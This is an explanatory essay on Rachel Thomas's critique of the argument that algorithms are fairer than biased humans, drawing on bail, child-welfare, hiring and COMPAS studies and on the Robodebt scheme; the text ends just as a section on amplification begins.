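# Rachel Thomas on algorithmic bias and the reply that humans are biased too

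## The argument that humans are biased too

Algorithmic bias means systematic and unjust differences in how a computer system treats groups of people. For example, a hiring program might mark down qualified women, or a risk score might flag harmless Black defendants as dangerous more often than harmless white ones. (Statisticians use "bias" more broadly, for any systematic error in an estimate, whether or not it wrongs anyone.) Courts, employers, lenders and welfare agencies now use software to make or guide decisions about people, and critics have documented many cases of algorithmic bias. A common reply is that people made these decisions before, and people are biased too.

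Alex P. Miller (2018) argued in the Harvard Business Review article *Want Less-Biased Decisions?* that algorithms usually reduce bias because the humans they replace are worse. Miller was a doctoral candidate at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School when the article appeared on 26 July. Rachel Thomas answered on her blog on 7 August. She agreed that humans make very biased decisions, but objected that organisations use software differently from how they use people.

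Thomas wrote her reply to Miller as someone who had built these systems and taught others to build them. She holds a doctorate in mathematics and has worked as a quantitative analyst, data scientist and software engineer. In 2016 she and Jeremy Howard founded fast.ai, a group that teaches deep learning to programmers. She later founded the Center for Applied Data Ethics at the University of San Francisco, which required its master's students in data science to take her data ethics course. Thomas (2026) recounts in *My friends all hate AI; I just joined an AI startup* that she burnt out, left the field in 2023 and took a master's degree in microbiology and immunology. In August 2026 she announced that she had joined Answer.AI, the company that fast.ai had grown into.

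### Miller's case

Miller called critical books and articles such as *Weapons of Math Destruction* and "Machine Bias" often insightful, and credited them with ending the idea that algorithms are purely objective. But the critics, he wrote, "rarely ask how well the systems they analyze would operate without algorithms". An official deciding whether to adopt a tool must choose between it and the agency's current process, so on this view the tool's flaws matter only in comparison with the flaws of that process. This argument, the comparative defence, holds that an algorithm should be judged against the human decisions it replaces, and that those decisions are often more biased.

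Miller also wrote that decades of research have found algorithms to be more accurate and less biased than the people they replace. He admitted that this sounds odd, since developers trained the algorithms on data full of historical prejudice. He answered that the algorithms are biased, but the humans are significantly more so. He also cited the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose work since the 1950s has shown that simple mathematical models beat experts at predicting outcomes in clinical settings.

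Miller called the result a Pareto improvement. Economists normally use the term for a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Miller used it for a policy that beats the alternative "on every outcome we care about", in this case accuracy and fairness. A policy can meet Miller's definition without meeting the usual one, because it can improve every average and still harm particular people.

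He conceded that an organisation should keep its current process if an algorithm turns out to have an unacceptable degree of bias by comparison. His position can therefore be tested case by case.

He offered five cases:

- **Mortgages.** Economists reported in 2002 that automated underwriting predicted default more accurately than manual underwriters did, and that approval rates rose, especially for underserved applicants.
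- **Job screening.** Bo Cowgill of Columbia Business School studied a software company that let an algorithm choose whom to interview. It picked more candidates without personal referrals or prestigious degrees than human screeners had.
- **Bail.** A team of computer scientists and economists calculated that an algorithm could jail far fewer New York City defendants with no increase in crime.
- **Child welfare.** A New York Times Magazine article judged that a screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, weighed biases less badly than human screeners had.
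- **Company directors.** Finance professors built an algorithm to select board members from historical data on public companies. Compared with its choices, real firms leaned towards men with large networks, board experience and a finance background.

Only the mortgage systems and the software company Cowgill studied actually replaced humans with algorithms, though Miller described all five cases that way. The bail and boardroom studies were calculations on past records, and in Allegheny County human screeners still made the decisions.

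### The New York bail simulation

The largest number in Miller's article comes from *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. The decision depends on a prediction of whether the defendant would flee or commit a crime if released. Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm to make that prediction from information judges have at the bail hearing, such as the current charge and the prior criminal record.

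An algorithm might improve on the people in its data partly because of what it is trained to predict. This one was trained to predict what released defendants went on to do, as far as official records show. A program trained to imitate the judges' decisions would have copied their mistakes directly.

Comparing the algorithm with the judges is hard because outcomes are known only for defendants whom the judges released. If the algorithm would free a man whom a judge jailed, nobody can look up whether he would have come back to court. Researchers could guess from released defendants with similar records, but those defendants are a poor guide if the judge saw something in the courtroom that isn't in the file, as may have happened.

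Kleinberg and colleagues got around this by using differences between judges. Some judges are more lenient than others, and cases reach them more or less at random, so their caseloads should be alike on average. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The algorithm chooses the ten riskiest of the lenient judge's 90 to send to jail, which leaves 80 free, the same number as under the strict judge. If those 80 commit fewer crimes than the strict judge's 80, the algorithm has chosen better. Because the lenient judge released all 90, their later conduct is on record, and the researchers don't have to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved.

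In one policy simulation, the algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the share of defendants in jail, or cut the jailing rate by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Violent crime fell too, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, examined the judges' mistakes in a 2023 lecture that became *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* on the APA Blog. Judges released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%. Of those released, 56.3% failed to return to court, and police rearrested 62.7%. Sunstein thinks judges give too much weight to the current charge, so they are lenient with high-risk defendants who face a minor charge and harsh on low-risk defendants who face a serious one. He also cautioned, as Miller's article does not, that although algorithms do better than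 humans across large populations, they are usually not spectacularly better and cannot tell what will happen in an individual case.

The study simulated this policy rather than testing it in New York's courts. The 41.9% figure assumes a court that follows the algorithm's ranking, but Kleinberg and colleagues noted that real judges may care about things the algorithm does not predict. Some of the high-risk people whom judges now release would also go to jail instead, so the policy is a Pareto improvement only in Miller's looser sense.

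Later work on real bail decisions does support his low opinion of human judgement. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. In a study reported by Courthouse News, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. His estimate is much more modest than the claim that humans in general are "remarkably bad" at such decisions.

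### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool is software used daily to give reports of possible child abuse or neglect a risk score. A county worker then decides whether to "screen in" each report, meaning to open an investigation. An investigation can protect a child, but it can also be intrusive and traumatic for a family that has done nothing wrong.

Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared what workers did with what the tool would have done alone, if the county had investigated every child with a high-risk label. The county then sent the team better data, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in their *Extended Analysis*, ran all the numbers again. These are the corrected figures for referrals where workers had a choice:

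| Who decides | Black children screened in | White children screened in | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 |
| Workers using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 |
| The tool alone (simulated) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 |

On this measure, the tool alone would have more than doubled the gap that existed before it was introduced. Different investigation rates do not prove bias by themselves, since families may differ in their need for help. But accuracy also differed more between Black and white children for the tool alone (13.6 points) than for workers using it (5.8 points).

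Miller had also written that algorithms perform this task much more accurately than humans. The original analysis seemed to support this, with 51.0% accuracy for the tool alone and 46.5% for workers with the tool. In the corrected data, accuracy was 48.4% for the tool alone and 50.4% for workers with the tool, and Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

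Workers narrowed the gap partly by ignoring information they thought irrelevant. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), the researchers' plain-language account, describes a worker who checked the parents' criminal and medical records only for signs of drug abuse and gave no weight to a prison term from ten years earlier. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, found no sign that workers followed or overrode recommendations in a way that added to racial disparities.

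None of this means that the tool did harm in practice. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) used the tool's introduction to estimate its effect and found that it reduced differences between Black and white children in both screening decisions and removals from home. Their analysis of errors suggests that welfare improved for both groups. A field experiment by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, *Better Together?* (2025), also found that giving child protection workers access to an algorithm's score reduced racial disparities in investigations of low-risk children.

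These results are compatible because they come from different comparisons. Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers with the tool to workers without it, while Cheng and colleagues compared workers with the tool to the tool alone. Racial disparity in Allegheny was therefore probably smallest when workers used the tool and larger when they worked without it, and it would probably have been much larger still if the tool had replaced them. Miller's argument supports replacing people where algorithms do better, but by his own concession the county was right not to do so here.

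### Experiments in hiring

Newer evidence comes from hiring experiments with real applicants. The largest, reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), covered 70,884 applications for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines and was run with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment company. After an initial screening, applicants were randomly assigned to speak to a human recruiter, speak to an AI voice agent, or choose between them. The voice agent followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and disclosed at the start that it was an AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision.

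Applicants in the AI group received a job offer 9.73% of the time, compared with 8.70% in the human group, a 12% relative increase. They were also 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to stay at least a month. The company's recruiters had predicted lower offer and retention rates. In an updated version of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) reported no decline in the productivity of the people hired. They attributed the gains to the consistency of AI interviews, which varied less than those of many separate recruiters and drew out more information relevant to hiring.

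The evidence on bias is weaker. In a survey, 3.30% of applicants in the AI group reported gender discrimination, against 5.98% in the human group. This measures applicants' perceptions, not whether women received a fairer share of offers. Recruiters reviewed both their own interviews and the AI's, and gave the AI's higher marks, so some of the extra offers may reflect easier marking. Easier marking is unlikely to explain the whole effect, because retention was also better in the AI group. Jabarian and Henkel also disclosed that Jabarian took an unpaid advisory position at the company after the study ended.

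People still made the final decision in the experiment, so it provides little evidence about the bias of an AI that makes the decision itself. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, coded 40 representative works on AI recruitment and found that none established that a system could safely make the final employment decision.

Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judgement more directly in *A Brave New World of Hiring*. They advertised three technology jobs in the United States, drew 3,296 applicants, and invited most of them to record answers to set questions. A widely used commercial AI tool and professional recruiters then scored the same 1,019 interviews on the same criteria. The tool used only transcripts, while the recruiters watched or listened to the recordings.

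The recruiters and the AI produced very different shortlists. Men made up 59% of the people interviewed, 62.9% of the recruiters' top tenth and 42.2% of the AI's. Applicants from underrepresented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic, made up 32% of the pool, about 30% of the recruiters' top tenth and 42.0% of the AI's.

The AI's shortlist is further from the makeup of the pool than the recruiters' is, so this result doesn't show that the AI is less biased. On average, the AI scored women a quarter of a standard deviation above men, while recruiters scored them about a tenth of a standard deviation below. Whether the AI corrected a human prejudice or introduced a new bias depends on who the better candidates were.

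Avery and colleagues looked up the applicants on LinkedIn a year later. Applicants with an AI score one standard deviation higher were 7.2 percentage points more likely to have a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the human score. When both scores were in the same model, the human score added almost no predictive power. This favours the AI, but only slightly in absolute terms, since its scores explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job. A new job is also an imperfect sign of merit, because it depends on the choices of other employers, some of whom may use the same tool.

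The scores leave out the applicants who dropped out when invited to a recorded interview. Only 40% of those invited to one completed it, against 68% of those invited to a live online interview. In the control group, which had no interview, 85% of applicants confirmed that they were still interested. Strong candidates dropped out as well as weak ones, and women's completion rate was 5.1 percentage points below men's. The format seems to have put people off more than the AI scoring did, because applicants who expected a human to score their recording dropped out at nearly the same rate. Although the AI scoring ranks women higher, an employer who adopted it along with the recorded interview would have fewer women to choose from.

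## Rachel Thomas's reply

Thomas accepted Miller's point about human bias, and had written about such bias, particularly in the tech industry, long before she wrote about biased software. In her 2020 lecture *Ethics for Data Science*, she went through some of the research. Doctors who read identical patient files were much less likely to recommend a helpful heart procedure if the file listed the patient as Black. Car sellers quoted Black buyers an opening price $700 higher. Landlords on Craigslist answered fewer messages from people with Black names. All-white juries were 16 percentage points more likely to convict a Black defendant than a white one, but juries with a single Black member convicted both at the same rate.

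By Miller's argument, findings like these are a reason to replace the people making the decisions. Thomas concluded instead that medical, sales, housing and court data probably all contain bias, because biased people made the decisions recorded in them.

She also told her students that people talk as if humans and algorithms were "plug and play", when replacing a person with an algorithm changes the whole system around the decision. A study can therefore measure humans and an algorithm correctly on the same cases and still poorly predict what happens once an agency installs the algorithm.

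### The 2018 post

Her reply to Miller rested on scale, appeals, trust and context. To illustrate scale, she cited a case from *Weapons of Math Destruction*, by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. A college student with bipolar disorder applied for summer jobs bagging groceries. Every store he tried screened applicants with the same psychometric software and turned him down. Human managers may share a prejudice, but they don't all make the same decision, so one of them might have hired him. Comparing the average bias of managers and software misses this harm, because the averages can be the same.

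She also wrote that organisations often install algorithms without an appeals process. Managers assume that software is objective, and they usually buy it to save money, while an appeals process would add costs. She cited a well-liked teacher who lost her job because of an algorithm and never found out why, and disabled people in Arkansas whose care hours were cut by a state computer program. The officials who use a score may not understand probabilities, and may not feel comfortable overriding a computer even when the rules allow it.

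Thomas argued that context matters because a prediction about a defendant is one small part of a court system. She described a panel that the statistician Kristian Lum organised with Elizabeth Bender, a former public defender, and Terrence Wilkerson, an innocent man who had been held because he could not afford bail. Bender said that a lawyer visiting a client at New York's Rikers Island jail rides a bus for two hours each way and gets 30 minutes with the client. Wilkerson said that innocent people often plead guilty to get out sooner. A more accurate risk score could change who ends up in jail, but it would not change these conditions for the people held there.

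This objection applies most strongly to Miller's bail and boardroom studies, because calculations on past records could not have detected any of these effects. Thomas gave examples but no rates, so her post shows that replacing people can go wrong in ways Miller did not count, but not how often.

She also rejected the choice that Miller offered. She wrote that asking how humans and machines together could make less biased decisions is more valuable than looking for the "least-terrible existing option". Officials usually have more than two options. Allegheny County, for example, gave its workers the tool instead of replacing them with it. Her question may still be unhelpful to an official who has to sign a contract this month.

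### How the case grew

The 2018 post does not mention feedback loops, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from, but Thomas had discussed them in a keynote earlier that year. InfoQ's *Analyzing and Preventing Unconscious Bias in Machine Learning* summarises the keynote, in which she explained how predictive policing can keep sending officers back to the same areas. She also warned that a model can amplify bias, meaning that its output is more skewed than its training data.

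By 2020 both ideas had moved to the front of her argument. Her lecture and Thomas's chapter *Data Ethics* (2020), which she co-wrote for fast.ai's deep learning textbook, answer the objection that humans are biased too with the same four points:

- Machine learning can create feedback loops.
- Machine learning can amplify bias, as when a model that guessed people's occupations missed women surgeons more often than men.
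- Organisations use algorithms differently from human decision-makers.
- Technology is power, and power brings responsibility.

Most of the 2018 post fits under Thomas's point that algorithms are used differently from human decision-makers. In the lecture, she listed misplaced trust, missing appeals, scale and low cost under that point. She thought low cost explained much of the rest, because appeals and error checks are expensive.

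Feedback loops and amplification strengthened Thomas's case because they affect how biased an algorithm is, which Miller was comparing with human bias. He treated an algorithm's bias as something an agency can measure before adopting the software, but a feedback loop could make the bias grow afterwards. Amplification would mean that software exaggerates the prejudices in its data. The point about power is weaker as a reply to Miller. It gives engineers a reason to be careful, but judges and employers hold power too, so it doesn't distinguish software from people.

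Thomas (2023) gave power a much larger role in *AI and Power*, an essay edited from a talk she gave in late 2021. She recast the earlier differences as ways machine learning centralises power. An agency can run a program cheaply on huge numbers of people, as the Australian government did with its Robodebt scheme, and repeat one error across all of them. The people affected often have no way to get a mistake fixed. When something goes wrong, the designer can blame the policymakers, the policymakers can blame whoever implemented the system, and everyone can blame the software. Thomas passed on the AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri's advice to ask how a system shifts power, not whether it is fair.

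This changes what evidence could answer her. In 2018 a critic could have replied by showing that a particular system was less biased than people, in practice as well as in theory. By 2023 Thomas held that police use of facial recognition to identify people protesting against police racism is unethical whether or not the technology works, so evidence of better accuracy would not answer that objection. She had complained in 2018 that Miller mentioned the critics' worry about "opaque, biased, and unaccountable tools" and then discussed only the bias. Her later essay discusses what he left out. But her claim that machine learning often centralises power is much harder to test than a claim about error rates, and she supported it with striking cases rather than a survey of systems.

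### Why "biased data" is too vague

Thomas also objected, on more technical grounds, to the way people discuss the problem. In *Getting Specific About Algorithmic Bias* (2019), a talk at the Python conference PyBay, she used case studies to illustrate different types of algorithmic bias and correct common misconceptions. In the abstract of a later talk, *Fairness, interpretability and diverse datasets are not enough*, she explained that the concept of "biased data" is often too generic to be useful. In *11 Short Videos About AI Ethics* (2021), she added that different types of bias require different interventions.

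Thomas's 2020 lecture took its types of bias from Suresh and Guttag's *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (2019). They describe two imaginary engineers who could both say they have "biased data", though more data helps only one of them. The first builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's, and it improves when she adds more photographs of women. Her colleague trains a program to rate job candidates, using ratings that human reviewers gave to earlier candidates, and it marks women down. He also collects many more records of women, but nothing changes, because the new records contain the same reviewers' prejudice.

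The smile detector suffered from representation bias, which arises when a group is too rare in the training data for the model to learn it well. Thomas's real example was Gender Shades, a 2018 study by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph. IBM's program was right for 99.7% of light-skinned men and about 65% of dark-skinned women. For women with the darkest skin, InfoQ reports error rates of up to 47%, barely better than a coin toss. Buolamwini and Gebru would have missed how badly the programs did on dark-skinned women if they had compared only men with women, or only light skin with dark.

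More varied photographs are a sensible remedy here, and Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a more balanced set. Suresh and Guttag use the same study to illustrate evaluation bias, which arises when the test data do not represent the people the system will be used on. Dark-skinned women made up only 7.4% and 4.4% of the images in two standard test sets, so a program could fail on them and still get an excellent overall score. The errors probably came from gaps in the training photographs, and they went unnoticed because the test photographs had gaps too.

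Thomas illustrated measurement bias, where the recorded quantity is a poor stand-in for the one that matters, with an example from medicine. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, used health records to find what best predicts a stroke, which might help an emergency department decide whom to treat first. The top two predictors, a previous stroke and cardiovascular disease, were unsurprising. The next were accidental injury, a benign breast lump, a colonoscopy and sinusitis.

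The odd results appear because, as Thomas explained, health records show who had symptoms, went to a doctor, had tests and received a stroke diagnosis, rather than everyone who had a stroke. People who see a doctor about sinusitis will also see one about a stroke, while people who cannot afford care may not go for either. An emergency department that relied on these predictions would favour patients who already get the most care. More records of the same kind would not fix this. Researchers would need a better measure of stroke, such as brain scans of both people who had sought care and people who had not.

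### COMPAS and two tests of fairness

Thomas used COMPAS as her example of historical bias, which is bias that already exists in the world the data describe. American courts use this commercial program in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It turns the answers to 137 questions, such as whether a defendant's parents ever went to jail, into a score from 1 to 10. Scores of 8 and above count as high risk, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*.

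In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their later records. Among defendants who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had wrongly labelled 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 24% of white defendants. According to *Algorithmic fairness*, it had also mislabelled white reoffenders as low risk almost twice as often as Black reoffenders.

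Thomas called this historical bias because any further data from the US criminal justice system would carry the same history. Suresh and Guttag instead classed COMPAS under measurement bias. Police patrol minority communities more heavily, so arrests are a distorted measure of crime. A system can have both biases, and collecting more of the same records would fix neither. A better measure of offending would reduce the measurement bias, but if past injustice has led to more crime in some neighbourhoods, even a perfect measure would include that crime.

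Thomas also objected that COMPAS achieves little with its 137 questions. In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found that a simple model using only a defendant's age and number of past convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS, and so were untrained people. Dressel and Farid recruited 400 participants online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. Participants predicted correctly 62% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS.

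Whether people predict as accurately as software may depend on the experiment's set-up. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* reports nearly identical results from repeating the experiment, but algorithms outperformed people on three other datasets. Their lead was especially large when participants weren't told after each answer whether they were right, and judges rarely get such prompt feedback. Dressel and Farid's participants also wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants than for white ones, even when the descriptions left out race. Dressel and Farid's study is therefore evidence against the claim that COMPAS is more accurate than people, but it gives little reason to think that people would be fairer.

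Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied to ProPublica that the program was equally accurate across groups, a position that the University of Chicago's *Fairness in AI/ML* (2023) summarizes. More precisely, its scores were about equally calibrated, meaning that a given score corresponded to roughly the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants. ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right, as an invented example shows.

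Suppose a program labels people high or low risk. In both group A and group B, police later rearrest 60% of the people labeled high risk and 20% of those labeled low risk. The labels mean the same thing in each group, so the program is equally calibrated. But the base rate, meaning the overall rate of rearrest, is 40% in group A and 30% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
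| High label, rearrested | 30 | 15 |
| High label, not rearrested | 20 | 10 |
| Low label, rearrested | 10 | 15 |
| Low label, not rearrested | 40 | 60 |
| False positive rate | 20 of 60 (33%) | 10 of 70 (14%) |

Group A's higher base rate puts more of its members in the high-risk category, and 40% of the people in that category are never rearrested. Group A therefore has twice as many false alarms and fewer harmless people.

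Alexandra Chouldechova set out the general relation in 2017:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × t

Here p is the base rate, v is the share of people with a high label whom police rearrest, and t is the share of rearrested people who had a high label. If the two groups have the same v but different p, their false positive rates can match only if t also differs. In the example, group A's false positive rate could fall to 14% only if the program gave a high label to 32% of the group's rearrested members instead of 75%. There is no conflict if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect. Neither was true in Broward County, where police rearrested about 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white ones.

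This arithmetic doesn't show that COMPAS is fair. If heavier policing inflates the rearrest rate of Black defendants, a score can be calibrated for rearrest and still overstate how much crime they commit. False positives also matter more when the result is jail than when it is an offer of help. Thomas acknowledged that there are many definitions of fairness, but said she knew nobody working on the subject who thought that what COMPAS does is right. However, a human judge whose predictions were equally calibrated would face the same conflict, so unequal false positive rates cannot show by themselves that software is less fair than the judges it advises.

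### Do humans and machines do better together?

Thomas proposed combining the strengths of people and machines. In 2018 she gave the example of chess, writing that teams of humans and computers played better than either alone. Many people believed this after a 2005 tournament open to any combination, in which two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters who also had computers. It is no longer true, because chess programs have become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing, and a player who overrides the program is more likely to make the move worse than better.

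Similar results appear outside chess. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. They expressed differences in Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. Teams of humans and AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

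When humans did better alone than the AI, the two together beat either one alone (0.46). When the AI did better alone, adding a human made it less accurate (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments that used the same design for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the team 69%. At identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people scored 81% and the team 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI.

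This counts against the simplest version of Thomas's proposal, in which the computer recommends and a person decides. Miller's cases are all decisions, and on decision tasks the teams did worse on average than the better partner alone (−0.27). If Miller is right that algorithms make these decisions more accurately than people do, giving a person the final say will usually reduce accuracy.

Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search the literature and extract results from 420 papers on generative AI. Human-AI teams again did better than humans alone (0.53) but worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever did better (−0.35), although only 54 experiments allowed the second comparison.

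Teams did better when humans and AI handled different parts of the task. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had assigned separate parts in advance, too few to support a conclusion. The link is clearer in the 2026 data, but Vaccaro and colleagues call it exploratory because those experiments may have differed in other ways. Dividing the work is also closer to what Thomas had in mind. She described fast.ai's idea of "augmented machine learning", which starts from what people do well instead of automating everything and leaving them to fill the gaps.

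These experiments measured things like accuracy, speed and quality, but Thomas was asking about bias. A team can be less accurate than an algorithm and still treat groups more equally. In Allegheny County, for example, the racial gap was smaller with workers in charge than it would have been with the tool alone. Thomas also wanted people in the process so that somebody could notice and correct mistakes, which a test on a fixed set of cases doesn't measure.

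## Scale and feedback loops: does automation make bias worse?

Thomas's discussion of scale and feedback loops combines three claims that need different evidence. One program can make far more decisions than the staff it replaces. It can repeat the same error for every employer or agency that uses it. Its errors can also grow through feedback loops. Only feedback loops would make the program itself more biased, but making more decisions and repeating the same errors can do harm even if the program is, on average, no more biased than people.

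### Robodebt and the volume of decisions

Thomas's main example of scale is Robodebt, a scheme that the Australian government ran from 2015 to 2019 to recover overpaid welfare benefits. She wrote that automation raised the number of debts from 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week.

Both numbers are real, but they count reviews and notifications rather than debts. The Royal Commission's report, excerpted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), explains that staff used to review about 20,000 files a year by hand, and some of those reviews ended in a debt. From September 2016, the automated system sent out 20,000 notifications a week, asking people to explain a mismatch between their tax records and the income they had declared. Many of these notifications led to debts. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaged income to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of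 those in the online system.

Thomas's fiftyfold increase describes the scheme at its busiest, and the increase over its whole life was smaller. Federal Court judge Jonathan Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people in a little over four years. That is about 100,000 people a year, at least five times the old number of reviews.

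The flaw was in how the system calculated income. Australian law bases a person's benefit on what they earn each fortnight, but the tax office often had only a total for the year. The system divided that total evenly across the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half. While on benefits she correctly reports no income. Robodebt divides her A$13,000 by 26 and assigns A$500 to every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$500 in each of the 13 fortnights when she was claiming. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 (a rule invented to keep the numbers simple), the system bills her A$200 for each of those fortnights, or A$2,600 in all, although she owes nothing. It could also add a 10% penalty.

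The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* quotes a former student who had almost exactly this experience. The student had worked full-time for six months and then claimed a student allowance, and the system spread the wages over the whole year. Irregular pay was common among the people most likely to need benefits. In 2014, about 53% of Australian casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next.

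Staff had previously caught many such errors. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching*, an officer would ask the employer when the person had earned the money. Robodebt dropped that step, and its predicted savings depended on dropping it.

Higher volume probably also raised the error rate. Staff had picked the files with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. According to barnoldlaw's excerpts, those 20,000 files a year had probably already yielded most of the money owed. Robodebt checked cases less carefully, but even with equally careful checks, when an agency moves on to weaker cases, a larger share of the people it accuses will be innocent.

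A defender of algorithms could fairly reply that people were to blame. Robodebt used simple division, not machine learning, and officials ran a manual version in 2015 that also relied on the tax data when people did not respond. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not be lawful. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission found in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) that one official intentionally misled colleagues preparing the proposal for cabinet. The scheme is therefore weak evidence about whether software judges cases worse than people do, but much better evidence for Thomas's point about cost, because the department could never have afforded to make this mistake so often by hand.

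The government has since refunded or cancelled the debts, and in 2022 it paid about A$112 million under an earlier settlement. On 23 June 2026 Beach approved a further A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, schedules fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027. People who chose an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

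### One screen for many employers

Kyle Behm was the student with bipolar disorder whom every grocery store turned down. In *Weapons of Math Destruction*, Cathy O'Neil recounts that he applied for a job at a Kroger supermarket and heard from a friend that he had failed the personality test. His father, a lawyer, saw that some of the questions resembled those used in psychiatric assessment, and gave seven companies notice of legal action.

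Simple arithmetic shows why a shared test matters. Suppose ten employers each reject half of their applicants, and everyone applies to all ten.

| | Employers decide independently | Employers share one screen |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of employers who accept an applicant | 5 | 5 |
| Applicants whom all ten reject | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 2 |
| Applicants whom all ten accept | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 2 |

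A comparison of average rejection rates, which Miller's argument invites, would find no difference between the two columns.

Real employers are not fully independent, since they may share a prejudice. If each of the ten, deciding separately, rejects a disabled applicant 80% of the time, all ten will reject about 11% of such applicants. If they share one screen that rejects 80%, all ten will reject the same 80%. Separate decisions therefore still help some applicants even when the bias is severe.

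To measure how far real models depart from independence, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, divided the share of people whom every model fails by the share expected if failures were independent. In the example above, that ratio would be 512. They found that training models on the same data reliably raised the ratio. Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to many tasks, had less consistent effects.

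Toups and colleagues (2023) applied the same idea to commercial systems for text, images and speech in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*. Some people got a wrong result from every system on the market. When one company improved its system, most of the gains went to people whom a competitor already classified correctly. The team also compared models with dermatologists at judging skin conditions. Both did worse for some skin tones, but only the models' shared failures showed a racial disparity. This supports Thomas unusually directly because it compares machines with people on harm that averages don't show.

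Buying from different vendors may not help much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues examined more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

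Shared screening does not necessarily reduce the number of jobs, though, because employers with a fixed number of vacancies will still fill them. When one applicant is rejected everywhere, another may have ten offers to choose from. Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg, in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, showed mathematically that a shared algorithm can match more applicants to their first choice. It also stops people from gaining an advantage by sending more applications. The people whom the algorithm misjudges are worse off, because they no longer have a second chance with an employer who would judge them differently.

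*Mobley v. Workday* puts this question before an American court. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued in 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent.

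In May 2025 Judge Lin let the age claim against Workday go forward as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over can join. Workday had told the court that employers using its tools rejected 1.1 billion applications in the period at issue. Lin found that applicants to many different employers had enough in common to sue together because they alleged that the same system had scored them. She did not decide whether the tools discriminate. A shared system can therefore make bias much easier to challenge in a single case than if the same prejudice were spread over thousands of separate managers.

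### Amplification

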